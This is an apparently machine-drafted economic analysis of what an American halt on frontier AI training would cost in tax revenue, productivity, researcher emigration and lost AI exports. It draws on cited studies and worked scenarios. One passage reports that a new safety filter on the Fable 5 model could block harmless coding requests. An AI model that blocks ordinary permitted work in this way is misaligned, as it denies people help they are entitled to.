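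Ohio, Arizona and Illinois have paused or ended their exemptions, which raises the revenue they could lose in a halt. If Ohio had been collecting the full $1.6 billion, a 15 per cent fall in purchases would have cost it $240 million. Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. A site that draws 80 megawatts around the clock would owe about $7.7 million a year, whether it was training models or running them.

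### AI in the federal projections

Federal revenue depends mostly on the size of the whole economy. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, projected in January that economic growth would average 1.8 per cent in 2027 and 2028, supported in part by the adoption of generative AI. In February it also expected wider adoption to speed up productivity growth in later years. Most proposed halts would let companies keep adopting existing models, so only part of this gain is at risk.

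The US Congressional Budget Office expects federal revenue of $70.2 trillion from 2027 to 2036, or 17.7 per cent of GDP, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). If a halt slowed GDP growth by 0.1 percentage points in each of those years and revenue stayed at the same share of GDP, the government would lose about $390 billion over the decade.

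Tax revenue might not stay the same share of GDP. Wages are subject to both income and payroll taxes, while companies pay 21 per cent on profits and can often defer it. If more capable AI replaced many workers, output could rise faster than revenue, and a halt would cost the government less than the GDP figures imply. According to The Center Square, former Congressional Budget Office director Douglas Elmendorf and two co-authors have modelled the federal budget under four scenarios, from broad productivity gains to permanent job losses. Elmendorf said he had seen no sign that Congress was working on the question.

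### A rough range for the annual loss

The table combines these estimates for an American halt, using GDP of $33 trillion, a federal tax share of 17.7 per cent and a state and local share of 8 per cent. It assumes that half of the fall in household spending becomes lost output, while the rest reduces imports or is offset by lower interest rates. The low figures are for a 10 per cent fall in the S&P 500 and the high figures are for a 28 per cent fall.

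| | Federal | State and local |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary, per year** | | |
| Cancelled orders and research | $1–29 billion | $1–13 billion |
| Lower household spending | $9–35 billion | $4–16 billion |
| Share awards, after employers' deductions | $3–8 billion | $2–5 billion |
| Corporate tax from ended deductions, after Nvidia's losses | gain of $1–17 billion | not estimated |
| Total | $12–55 billion | $7–34 billion |
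| **Permanent, per year** | | |
| GDP 0.2 to 1 per cent lower | $12–58 billion | $5–26 billion |
| **One-off, in total** | | |
| Capital gains tax | $230–640 billion | $50–130 billion |

The temporary losses would be largest in the first year or two. The range for the permanent loss is based on growth being a tenth of a percentage point slower for two years at the low end and ten years at the high end, with the country never catching up. This loss would build up gradually, so adding the two annual ranges together would overstate the loss in the first year.

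Spread over ten years, the one-off federal loss comes to $23–64 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of projected revenue. The state figure, which assumes an average tax rate of 5 per cent on gains, is probably too low. The crash scenario from California's Legislative Analyst's Office implies that California alone would lose $90–120 billion over three years, although that includes tax on pay as well as on capital gains.

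## Slower productivity growth: what newer models add to older ones

The estimate of permanent tax losses assumed that a halt would lower annual growth by 0.1 percentage points. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much productivity growth would come from AI models not yet trained. A country that stops frontier development can usually keep the models it already has, and most of its companies have barely begun to use them.

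Existing models can also become more useful without a new training run. In the forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) notes that companies could still improve the software around a model, run it more cheaply and reorganise their work to suit it. He also considers letting them fine-tune it with perhaps a hundredth of the computation used to train it. The Sanders–Casar pause would forbid fine-tuning covered systems but would probably allow the other changes.

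In his model of share prices on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey assumed that half of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training runs, and he also tried a quarter and four fifths. All three figures are guesses. Most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity cover only the gain from models that already exist.

### Estimates of the gain from present models

The usual method multiplies two numbers. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, writes it roughly as follows:

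gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If a tool cuts costs by 10 per cent in activities that make up 5 per cent of GDP, the country's productivity rises by 0.5 per cent. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, assumes that about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI and that companies will find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, so it may fit language models badly. In experiments with writing and customer service, AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs on average. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so AI cuts their overall cost by about 15 per cent. On these assumptions, productivity rises by about 0.7 per cent over ten years (0.046 × 0.15), or 0.07 percentage points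 a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. The estimate could also be far too low, because the formula leaves out new products and faster research. The age of the experiments matters more for the cost of a halt. They tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so they measure a gain that a country would keep if it halted development in 2026.

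Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applies the same formula for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He counts 40 per cent of labour income as exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, partly because he includes tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent. He also assumes that labour savings will grow from 25 per cent with current tools to 40 per cent over the coming decades. He projects that productivity will be 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 than without AI. The gains come fastest in the early 2030s, at about 0.2 percentage points a year, and fade as companies run out of tasks to automate.

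Arnon's figures allow a rough split between the gains from present and future models, because the growth in savings from 25 to 40 per cent depends on better technology. If savings stayed at 25 per cent, the gain in 2075 would be about 2.3 per cent of GDP (3.7 × 25/40) instead of 3.7 per cent. A permanent halt would therefore cost about 1.4 per cent of GDP, or about 0.03 percentage points of growth a year over fifty years. The loss should be somewhat larger than this, since Arnon also expects companies to find more tasks worth automating.

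Anthropic's estimate is much higher. It had its model, Claude, review 100,000 of its conversations with users and judge how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user took with it. The average time saving was about 80 per cent. Anthropic then weighted the tasks by their share of the country's wages. It estimated that if everyone adopted Claude or a similar system within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1. The calculation assumes that the models' abilities stay fixed over the decade, so a halt would not reduce any of this growth.

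Claude's time estimates are weak evidence for such a large number. On software tasks with recorded durations, their rank correlation with the true times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Anthropic also could not count the time people spent checking Claude's work outside the conversation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic (2026) later cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year after allowing for Claude's failures, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for parts of a job that AI can't speed up. If labour's share is 0.64, as Anthropic assumes, that is 0.4 to 0.5 points of total factor productivity.

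| Estimate | Gain in total factor productivity, points a year | Models assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Early models |
| Arnon | 0.15 on average to 2035 | Present models, with gradual improvement |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.1 | Present models, unchanged for ten years |
| The Decoder, on Anthropic's revision | 0.4–0.5 | Present models, after failures and bottlenecks |

Quoting the 1.1 points as the growth lost to a halt therefore includes growth that the country would keep. Only Arnon makes any allowance for future models, so the table doesn't show that they would add little. Anthropic expects AI to keep improving rapidly and describes its first figure as perhaps an approximate lower bound.

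### Slow adoption

The gains from present models will take years to arrive, because companies adopt them slowly. The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half. Larger firms are generally ahead of smaller ones, but Soto and colleagues cite surveys where many firms report using AI and their use remains shallow.

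They also looked for an effect on productivity by industry. Output per hour has grown faster in industries with high exposure to AI, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality. But the trends in all three of their exposure groups have been fairly steady, so AI has probably not caused much of the difference yet.

Big companies are using more AI without earning visibly more from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

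Even in software, where AI has spread fastest, much of the gain does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

One reason may be that people have to check the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been accepted. Developers went from writing 21 pull requests a month to 44, but it took ten months. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The company did not have to withdraw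 changes more often afterwards, although that is a coarse measure of quality.

Individual gains also built up slowly. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it. After adjusting for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the total gain at 46 per cent by April 2026. If practice explains most of this, the company would have kept gaining under a halt. But three new Claude models came out during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from that of practice. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did.

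In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) similarly found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to succeed at them. Some of these users may have been better at using Claude from the start.

Some of the obstacles to adoption may come from the models' own weaknesses, so slow adoption doesn't prove that better models are unnecessary. A more reliable model would need less checking, for example. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, though the latter effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A model that could handle old code would be useful to any bank or government office that still depends on such code.

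### What the newest models add

Newer models can complete work that older ones can't. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months later. The tasks mostly involve software and machine learning, and as Soto and colleagues point out, the measure doesn't account for whether using the model would be worth the cost.

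Customers also pay more for the newest models. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million word fragments sent to Claude Fable 5 and $50 per million it produced. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that this was twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8 and about five times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Some customers must have thought Fable 5 worth the extra money, but they could save it for their hardest problems and use a cheaper model for everything else.

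A government order let researchers test how much developers lost without Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, an American export-control directive cut off all customers from it for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 had solved 80 per cent of the 731 public software problems in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and Opus 4.8 had solved 69.2 per cent, a difference of about 79 problems.

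The lead made little measurable difference in real work. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua also studied developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026, and found that their merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2).

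Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. If that is typical, a model that solves harder problems will help little until people give it different tasks.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about the effects of a halt. More than 90 per cent of the pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 appeared, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had merged 95 per cent of their own pull requests, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. It also doesn't show how long the work took. Fable 5 also returned from its suspension with restrictions. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes a temporary limit on subscribers' use and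 a new safety filter that could block harmless coding requests. In the two weeks after the model returned, only 27 per cent of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5, down from 82 per cent before the suspension.

An even bigger problem is that Opus 4.8 was less than two weeks older than Fable 5. Losing the newest model for 19 days is much milder than working with a three-year-old model while foreign competitors use new ones.

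Hua cites one experiment with a larger effect. Merali (2025) gave people consulting, data-analysis and management tasks and found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time they needed by about 8 per cent, which would let them do almost 9 per cent more work in the same time. In Hua's results, developers who upgraded merged 2.4 per cent more pull requests a week than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −4.9 to +10.2 per cent, so it does not rule out a gain of that size. None of the upgrades represented a full year of progress, which would also make their effect smaller.

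### How quickly frontier abilities become cheap

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks. A company that waits that long can therefore get roughly the same abilities without paying frontier developers' prices.

Prices for a fixed level of ability also fall quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million word fragments in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Models had nearly mastered that test by then, and prices for harder tasks may fall more slowly.

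The advantage of having the best model usually lasts for months, so a halt of a few months would do users little harm. A halt lasting years could leave a country more than four months behind, because developers of open-weight models learn from the frontier by copying published methods and sometimes by training on the leading models' answers. If American developers stopped, the others would have less to copy.

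Suppose that after an American halt, progress abroad slowed to half the old worldwide pace, and that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier when the halt began. Three years later, open-weight models would have advanced by a year and a half, while the frontier would have advanced by three years without the halt. American companies that could use foreign open-weight models would then be about 1.8 years behind where they would otherwise have been, compared with three years if they had only the models that existed when the halt began.

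### The cost of falling behind

A simple formula turns such a delay into lost output:

yearly loss ≈ annual gain from new capability × years behind

"Years behind" means the gap between the models a country uses and those it would be using without the halt. The annual gain is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured it for a whole economy. The low case below uses the 0.03 per cent of GDP derived from Arnon's projection.

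The other cases start from Merali's estimate that each year of progress cuts task time by 8 per cent. Labour makes up about 55 per cent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 4.4 per cent a year. That saving is worth 0.2 per cent of GDP if it applies to the 4.6 per cent of the economy in Acemoglu's estimate. The middle case assumes that companies have adopted AI for only half of those tasks, which halves the figure to 0.1 per cent. The high case assumes full adoption across the 10 per cent of the economy that Arnon expects AI to affect, which gives about 0.4 per cent.

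| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual gain from new capability | 0.03% of GDP | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Yearly loss when one year behind | $10 billion | $33 billion | $132 billion |
| Yearly loss when three years behind | $30 billion | $99 billion | $396 billion |
| Yearly loss when ten years behind | $99 billion | $330 billion | $1.3 trillion |

These amounts are losses in a single year, assuming GDP of $33 trillion. If the country falls behind at a steady rate, the total loss over the halt is half the final year's loss times the number of years, so it grows with the square of the halt's length. In the middle case, the total is about $17 billion for a one-year halt, $150 billion for three years and $1.65 trillion for ten.

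The middle case matches the tenth of a point assumed for tax revenue, but the range around it is wide. If Hua's results held for the rest of the economy, the annual gain would be close to zero. If companies used AI for all of the 40 per cent of work that Arnon counts as exposed, which is far more than they do so far, the gain would be about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year.

The formula probably overstates the loss in the first year or two, because a firm that has not yet adopted current models loses nothing when the next one is not released. The loss should then grow faster than in the table, as more firms come to depend on AI and reach the limits of the old models.

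Even if the country adopted the best foreign models as soon as the halt ended, it would need more time to reorganise work around them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, which placed no limit on developers' use of AI, output took ten months to double.

### If AI speeds up research

The formula gives every year of progress the same value. If newer models speed up research, each year's gain could be larger than the last. Suppose the gain starts at 0.1 per cent of GDP and doubles every three years. A country three years behind then loses about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, instead of the 0.3 per cent the formula gives. A country ten years behind loses 3.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or almost $1.2 trillion a year.

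If the gain doubled every year, the calculated loss after ten years would exceed today's GDP, so the formula is useless for growth that fast.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. But the Fable 5 study shows that better scores don't necessarily lead to more finished work, so the economic gain may grow much more slowly than models' abilities.

A country that halted frontier AI development would still benefit from faster research abroad in medicine or materials. Its hospitals could buy a drug that foreign scientists had discovered with a better model, and its engineers could read foreign papers. It would therefore lose less from lacking newer models in its laboratories than from lacking them in its offices. A small country could rely almost entirely on foreign discoveries. But the United States does so much of the world's research that slower work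 in its laboratories would leave fewer discoveries for anyone to use.

Most of that loss would also come late. A drug typically takes about a decade to get from discovery to approval, so if a three-year halt prevented a discovery, patients might not be affected until long after the halt had ended.

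## Firms and researchers moving abroad

A country that halts frontier AI development could fall further behind if its researchers, money and chips move to other countries and speed up development there. Leakage is the share of the halted activity that resumes abroad. If American developers stop $100 billion of research a year and foreign research rises by $20 billion as a result, leakage is 20 per cent. Growth that foreign developers had already planned does not count as leakage.

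Leakage can happen without anyone moving, for example if a Chinese laboratory hires more Chinese graduates because its American rivals have stopped. An American researcher who moves to Toronto to work on weather forecasts does not add to leakage, because that is not frontier AI work. A halt can also cost a country little even when leakage is high. If Google continued its frontier research in London, its American shareholders would still collect much of the profit, although the halt would do less to reduce the risk from AI.

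### What can leave, and how fast

Model weights can be sent abroad within minutes. The 2024 Llama model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in 11 minutes. Only the law and the developer's security can prevent this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The 2026 order that cut customers off from Fable 5 for 19 days suggests that the government could restrict a particular model again at short notice. Stolen or smuggled weights would lose value quickly, since open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months.

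Researchers could leave within weeks or months, depending on visas. OpenAI and Anthropic have research offices in London and Zurich, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some staff could transfer without changing employer. Foreign staff who lost their jobs might have to leave, because someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days to find another sponsor. Californian courts do not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there could join a foreign rival immediately, though they could not legally take trade secrets with them. British courts sometimes enforce non-compete agreements, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to agreements lasting up to a year.

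A government can forbid its citizens to do certain work even after they leave. Since October 2022, American export rules have barred citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, wherever they live, and some American engineers left Chinese companies as a result. Congress could write a similar rule for frontier training, but it would not cover a French or Indian researcher who had been in California on a temporary visa and gone home. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office proposes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause, but does not specify whether they would apply to an American working in Paris.

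A company can register a new headquarters abroad in a few months, but this may gain it little. American tax law still treats the company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new foreign parent. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill would force an offending company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A developer with American customers and offices would still risk this penalty wherever it had its headquarters. A new foreign company founded by its former employees would be harder to penalise.

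An AI company can move abroad quickly, but its old government can still interfere. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

Data centres are the slowest part of an AI company to move. Chips can be shipped in weeks, but a large new site with its own power supply usually takes years to build, so a developer that wanted to move quickly would have to rent space in existing data centres. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the 10,000 chips needed to reach 10^25 operations in a month use only 14 megawatts, which many foreign sites could supply. A run fifty times larger would occupy 200,000 chips for about 72 days and draw 280 megawatts. Few sites outside the United States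 and China could host it, and American companies own many of the chips at those sites. The US government could forbid those companies to rent out the chips for frontier training, and could ban further chip exports.

A halt would push much more AI development abroad if it left chip exports and foreign rentals unrestricted than if it controlled them, even if the same number of researchers left.

### Evidence from visa limits

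Multinational companies can hire new people at their foreign offices instead of moving existing staff. In 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and in years of high demand the government has allotted them by lottery. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2019) matched visa records with confidential data on the foreign offices of American multinationals. She compared companies that depended heavily on the visas with companies that didn't, before and after the limit fell. She also compared lucky and unlucky companies in the lotteries, which is a better test because chance decided which companies got fewer visas.

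Both methods gave the same answer. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) reports that after the visa limit fell, visa-dependent companies increased employment at their foreign offices by 27 per cent more than other companies. In a later version of her paper, Glennon (2020) estimated that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa refused, and that the most globalised ones hired 0.9. Most of the growth was in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive jobs were the most affected.

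Like the most globalised companies in her data, frontier developers do a great deal of research and already have foreign offices. If a halt ended the frontier work of 10,000 people and developers hired 0.4 to 0.9 people abroad for each of them, 4,000 to 9,000 jobs would reappear in other countries. That estimate is probably too high, because the visa limit left the work itself legal everywhere, so a company could divide a project between Seattle and Vancouver. Under a ban, the Seattle staff would be committing a crime by doing their part, and the parent company might not be allowed to pay for the work in Vancouver either.

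### Evidence from stem cells

The restrictions on stem cell research after 2001 were more like a halt in one respect, because the government was trying to discourage a particular line of research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any tissue, but obtaining them typically destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new ones with private or state money.

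*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect of the 2001 US limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research by counting later papers that cited the field's founding articles. It compared the trend with citations to early work on RNA interference, a field of genetics that emerged at about the same time and was not covered by the policy. American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely by finding other funding, and those with foreign co-authors also had smaller declines.

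Over a longer period the loss is hard to see. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010. Scientists based in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of them, compared with 29 per cent of papers on other stem cells in the same years. The two studies are compatible, because both find an early lag and the longer count includes more of the years when American states were funding the work, with $250 million in 2007 alone.

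A criminal ban would block most of the ways American scientists recovered, since it would apply to private and state money too. A better comparison is with the ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where embryonic stem cell research was typically illegal. Scientists in these countries contributed to 11 per cent of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells. Some of that gap may reflect local attitudes, which would have discouraged the research even without a law. The figures also don't show whether the scientists emigrated or studied something else.

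Surveys suggest that many American stem cell scientists considered moving in the mid-2000s. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) reports a late 2005 survey of 1,033 of them, which received 365 usable answers. About 34 per cent of laboratory heads said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent in less contentious fields. A related article by Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as others to have received a foreign job offer. An estimated 12 per cent had both a foreign and a domestic offer.

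Few scientists seem to have left the United States over the federal limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research. Publication records show a brief rise in moves abroad in 2003, but it was too small to distinguish from chance and soon reversed. By then California had promised $3 billion for the research, so scientists who disliked the federal policy could move there instead of abroad. A national ban on AI training would apply in every state, so AI researchers would not have that option.

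### Evidence from taxes

Economists have measured how scientists respond to taxes, which are a much weaker deterrent than prison. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) tracked the top 5 per cent of American patent holders between 1977 and 2010. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 per cent relative to another, net migration to it rose by about 1.8 per cent in the long run, and its number of star scientists grew by 0.4 per cent a year. The effect was small at first and grew as people and companies had time to relocate.

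Moving to another country is harder, and how readily people do it depends heavily on whether they are already foreigners where they live. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) studied the world's most successful inventors. It found that a 1 per cent rise in the share of income a country lets them keep increased the number of foreign inventors living there by about 1 per cent, but the number of domestic inventors by only 0.03 per cent. The paper also found that inventors respond less to taxes in a country where their employer does much of its research, as is the case for most frontier AI staff in California.

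Applying these estimates to a halt gives a rough forecast, but it stretches the evidence a long way. Suppose permitted work in the United States pays $400,000, while foreign laboratories offer the $800,000 that frontier researchers earned before the halt. Treating this as a halving of after-tax income implies that about 2 per cent of the American researchers and half of the foreign ones would leave. If 60 per cent of the researchers are foreign, about 31 per cent of the whole group would leave. The tax changes in the data were far smaller and, unlike a halt, did not stop anyone from continuing the same work at home. The forecast also assumes that foreign laboratories would match frontier pay, which few foreign employers could do.

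### Where AI researchers come from

The assumption that 60 per cent are foreign is close to the best-known count. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 37 per cent took their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. The country of a first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, and conference authors differ from the staff of frontier developers, who publish less.

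More recent evidence shows that researchers already in the United States mostly stay, but fewer are arriving. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by more than half in the last year alone.

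China also depends less on returning emigrants than it once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of roughly 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. China could therefore expand its research during an American halt even if nobody moved there.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. The filing fee in 2017 was at most $6,460, according to Glennon. Spread over the visa's six-year maximum, the new charge is about 2 per cent of an $800,000 annual salary, so frontier developers could easily afford it, but start-ups would find it much harder. Foreign students who graduate in the United States and change their status there are exempt, which further limits the effect on AI research. The fee cannot explain most of the fall in arrivals,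 which began years earlier.

The $100,000 US visa fee could matter more after a halt than before one. An American employer could have to pay it to rehire a foreign researcher who had gone home and let their visa lapse, on top of whatever it took to persuade them to return.

### Offers from abroad

Several governments have tried to attract researchers from the United States since 2025. The European Union announced €500 million over three years, and Britain set up a £54 million fund. Canada budgeted C$1.7 billion over 13 years to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. China introduced the K visa in October 2025, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer.

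Most of this money is for universities and would pay few researchers at frontier salaries. The British fund, worth about $72 million, could pay 90 researchers $800,000 each for one year. Private laboratories or a Gulf state's investment fund could afford to hire thousands, but they would also need chips, which cost far more than staff.

Permissive laws attract scientists too. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that such laws helped predict which countries stem cell scientists preferred. China's appeal to scientists in the United States was largely limited to the Chinese diaspora. That group is very large in AI, so China might gain more from an American ban on AI training than it did from the limits on stem cell research.

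AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if the state blocked their plans to restructure the company. OpenAI again said it had no plans to leave. These threats were easy to make and may have been meant to influence regulators. But the companies could comply with those rules and stay in business, whereas a ban on frontier development would end their main research programme.

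### If a fifth of the researchers left

The estimate of lost income tax assumed that 10,000 researchers moved from jobs paying $800,000 to permitted work paying $400,000. This scenario assumes that a fifth of them emigrate instead, a share between the 31 per cent calculated from the tax studies and the very small share of stem cell scientists who moved. It uses researchers' pay as an estimate of the value of what they produce.

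The 2,000 who leave take $1.6 billion of yearly output with them. The 8,000 who stay produce $3.2 billion a year less than before, because their new work is worth half as much. The direct loss is $4.8 billion a year, or about 0.015 per cent of GDP. It would still have been $4 billion if everyone had stayed, so emigration accounts for only a sixth of the loss and the change of work for the rest.

Other local companies also lose spillovers, the benefits of having skilled people nearby. Engineers change jobs, exchange ideas and start companies together. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Moretti found that inventors produce roughly 0.7 per cent more patents when the number of inventors in their field and city is 10 per cent higher.

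Suppose the frontier researchers work among 100,000 other engineers who each produce $400,000 a year. If everyone contributes equally to the cluster, losing 2,000 researchers shrinks it by 1.8 per cent and costs the other companies about $50 million a year. If a frontier researcher contributes as much as ten ordinary engineers, the cluster shrinks by 10 per cent and the loss is about $290 million a year.

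| Yearly loss | Everyone stays | A fifth leave |
|---|---|---|
| Output of those who leave | none | $1.6 billion |
| Lower output of those who stay | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Spillovers to other local companies | none | $0.05–0.29 billion |
| Total | $4 billion | $4.9–5.1 billion |

The first column assumes that researchers who stay are as useful to their neighbours as before. They might be more useful, since other industries could afford to hire them. The researchers who left would have kept most of the $1.6 billion as income, so the people who remain lose mainly the spillovers and some tax revenue.

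The total could also be too high because pay may overstate what researchers produce. Developers have been bidding against each other for the same few people, and part of an $800,000 salary may only serve to keep someone from joining a rival. On the other hand, the example leaves out the cost of starting again. Clusters take much longer to form than to break up, and if a halt ended after three years, developers would have to rebuild teams whose most experienced members had settled elsewhere.

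### Why most might stay

Researchers would probably stay or leave in groups. When Levine asked laboratory heads to name the most important factor in a move, 37 per cent chose the strength of the new institution's network of collaborators, while 15 per cent chose state funding for stem cell research. Frontier AI researchers would likewise want to go where colleagues and chips already were. This could keep almost everyone at home, but it could also lead to a sudden departure if one well-funded laboratory persuaded a whole team to move.

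The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. People who sign public statements are not a random sample of their colleagues, so this shows only that some staff would comply with a ban willingly. The prospect of prison, or of being unable to return to the United States, would deter many others from moving abroad.

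Researchers would also have fewer places to go if other governments adopted similar bans. The stem cell case gives only limited reason to expect this. Furman and colleagues found that few countries changed their policies radically in response to American policy, but Britain, Israel and several Asian countries generally increased their commitment to the field and hoped to gain an advantage. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people described American reluctance as an opportunity.

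Foreign governments might respond differently to an American halt in AI than they did to American restrictions on stem cell research. They had little reason to fear that research, but some are building their own frontier models largely because they fear depending on American ones. A halt would weaken that motive, though it would also give them a chance to lead the industry, and China has the most to gain from that.

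Leakage would fall substantially if the few other countries able to host a large training run adopted the same limits. Such a run needs hundreds of megawatts of power and a larger number of advanced chips than most countries have, whereas stem cell researchers needed only a laboratory. A researcher who moved to any other country would therefore have little computing power for training models.

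## Buying frontier AI from abroad and losing exports of it

Most countries have never had a frontier developer, but their companies still use frontier models. A country that halted its own development could also buy access from abroad. It would lose its developers' profits and exports, but its users would keep most of the benefits of AI as long as foreign developers sold comparable models and the law let people buy them. The United States can't count on either condition, because the developers it would stop supply everyone else.

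### How the loss divides between developers and users

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Suppose American developers charge $10 per million tokens (word fragments) that a model produces, and running the model costs them $6. Americans buy 10 billion of these million-token units a year. Each $1 increase in price cuts those sales by a billion units, so nobody buys at $20. Buyers' gains range from almost $10 a unit to nothing and average $5, so consumer surplus is $50 billion. The developers make $40 billion on these sales before research costs, plus $32 billion on 8 billion units sold abroad.

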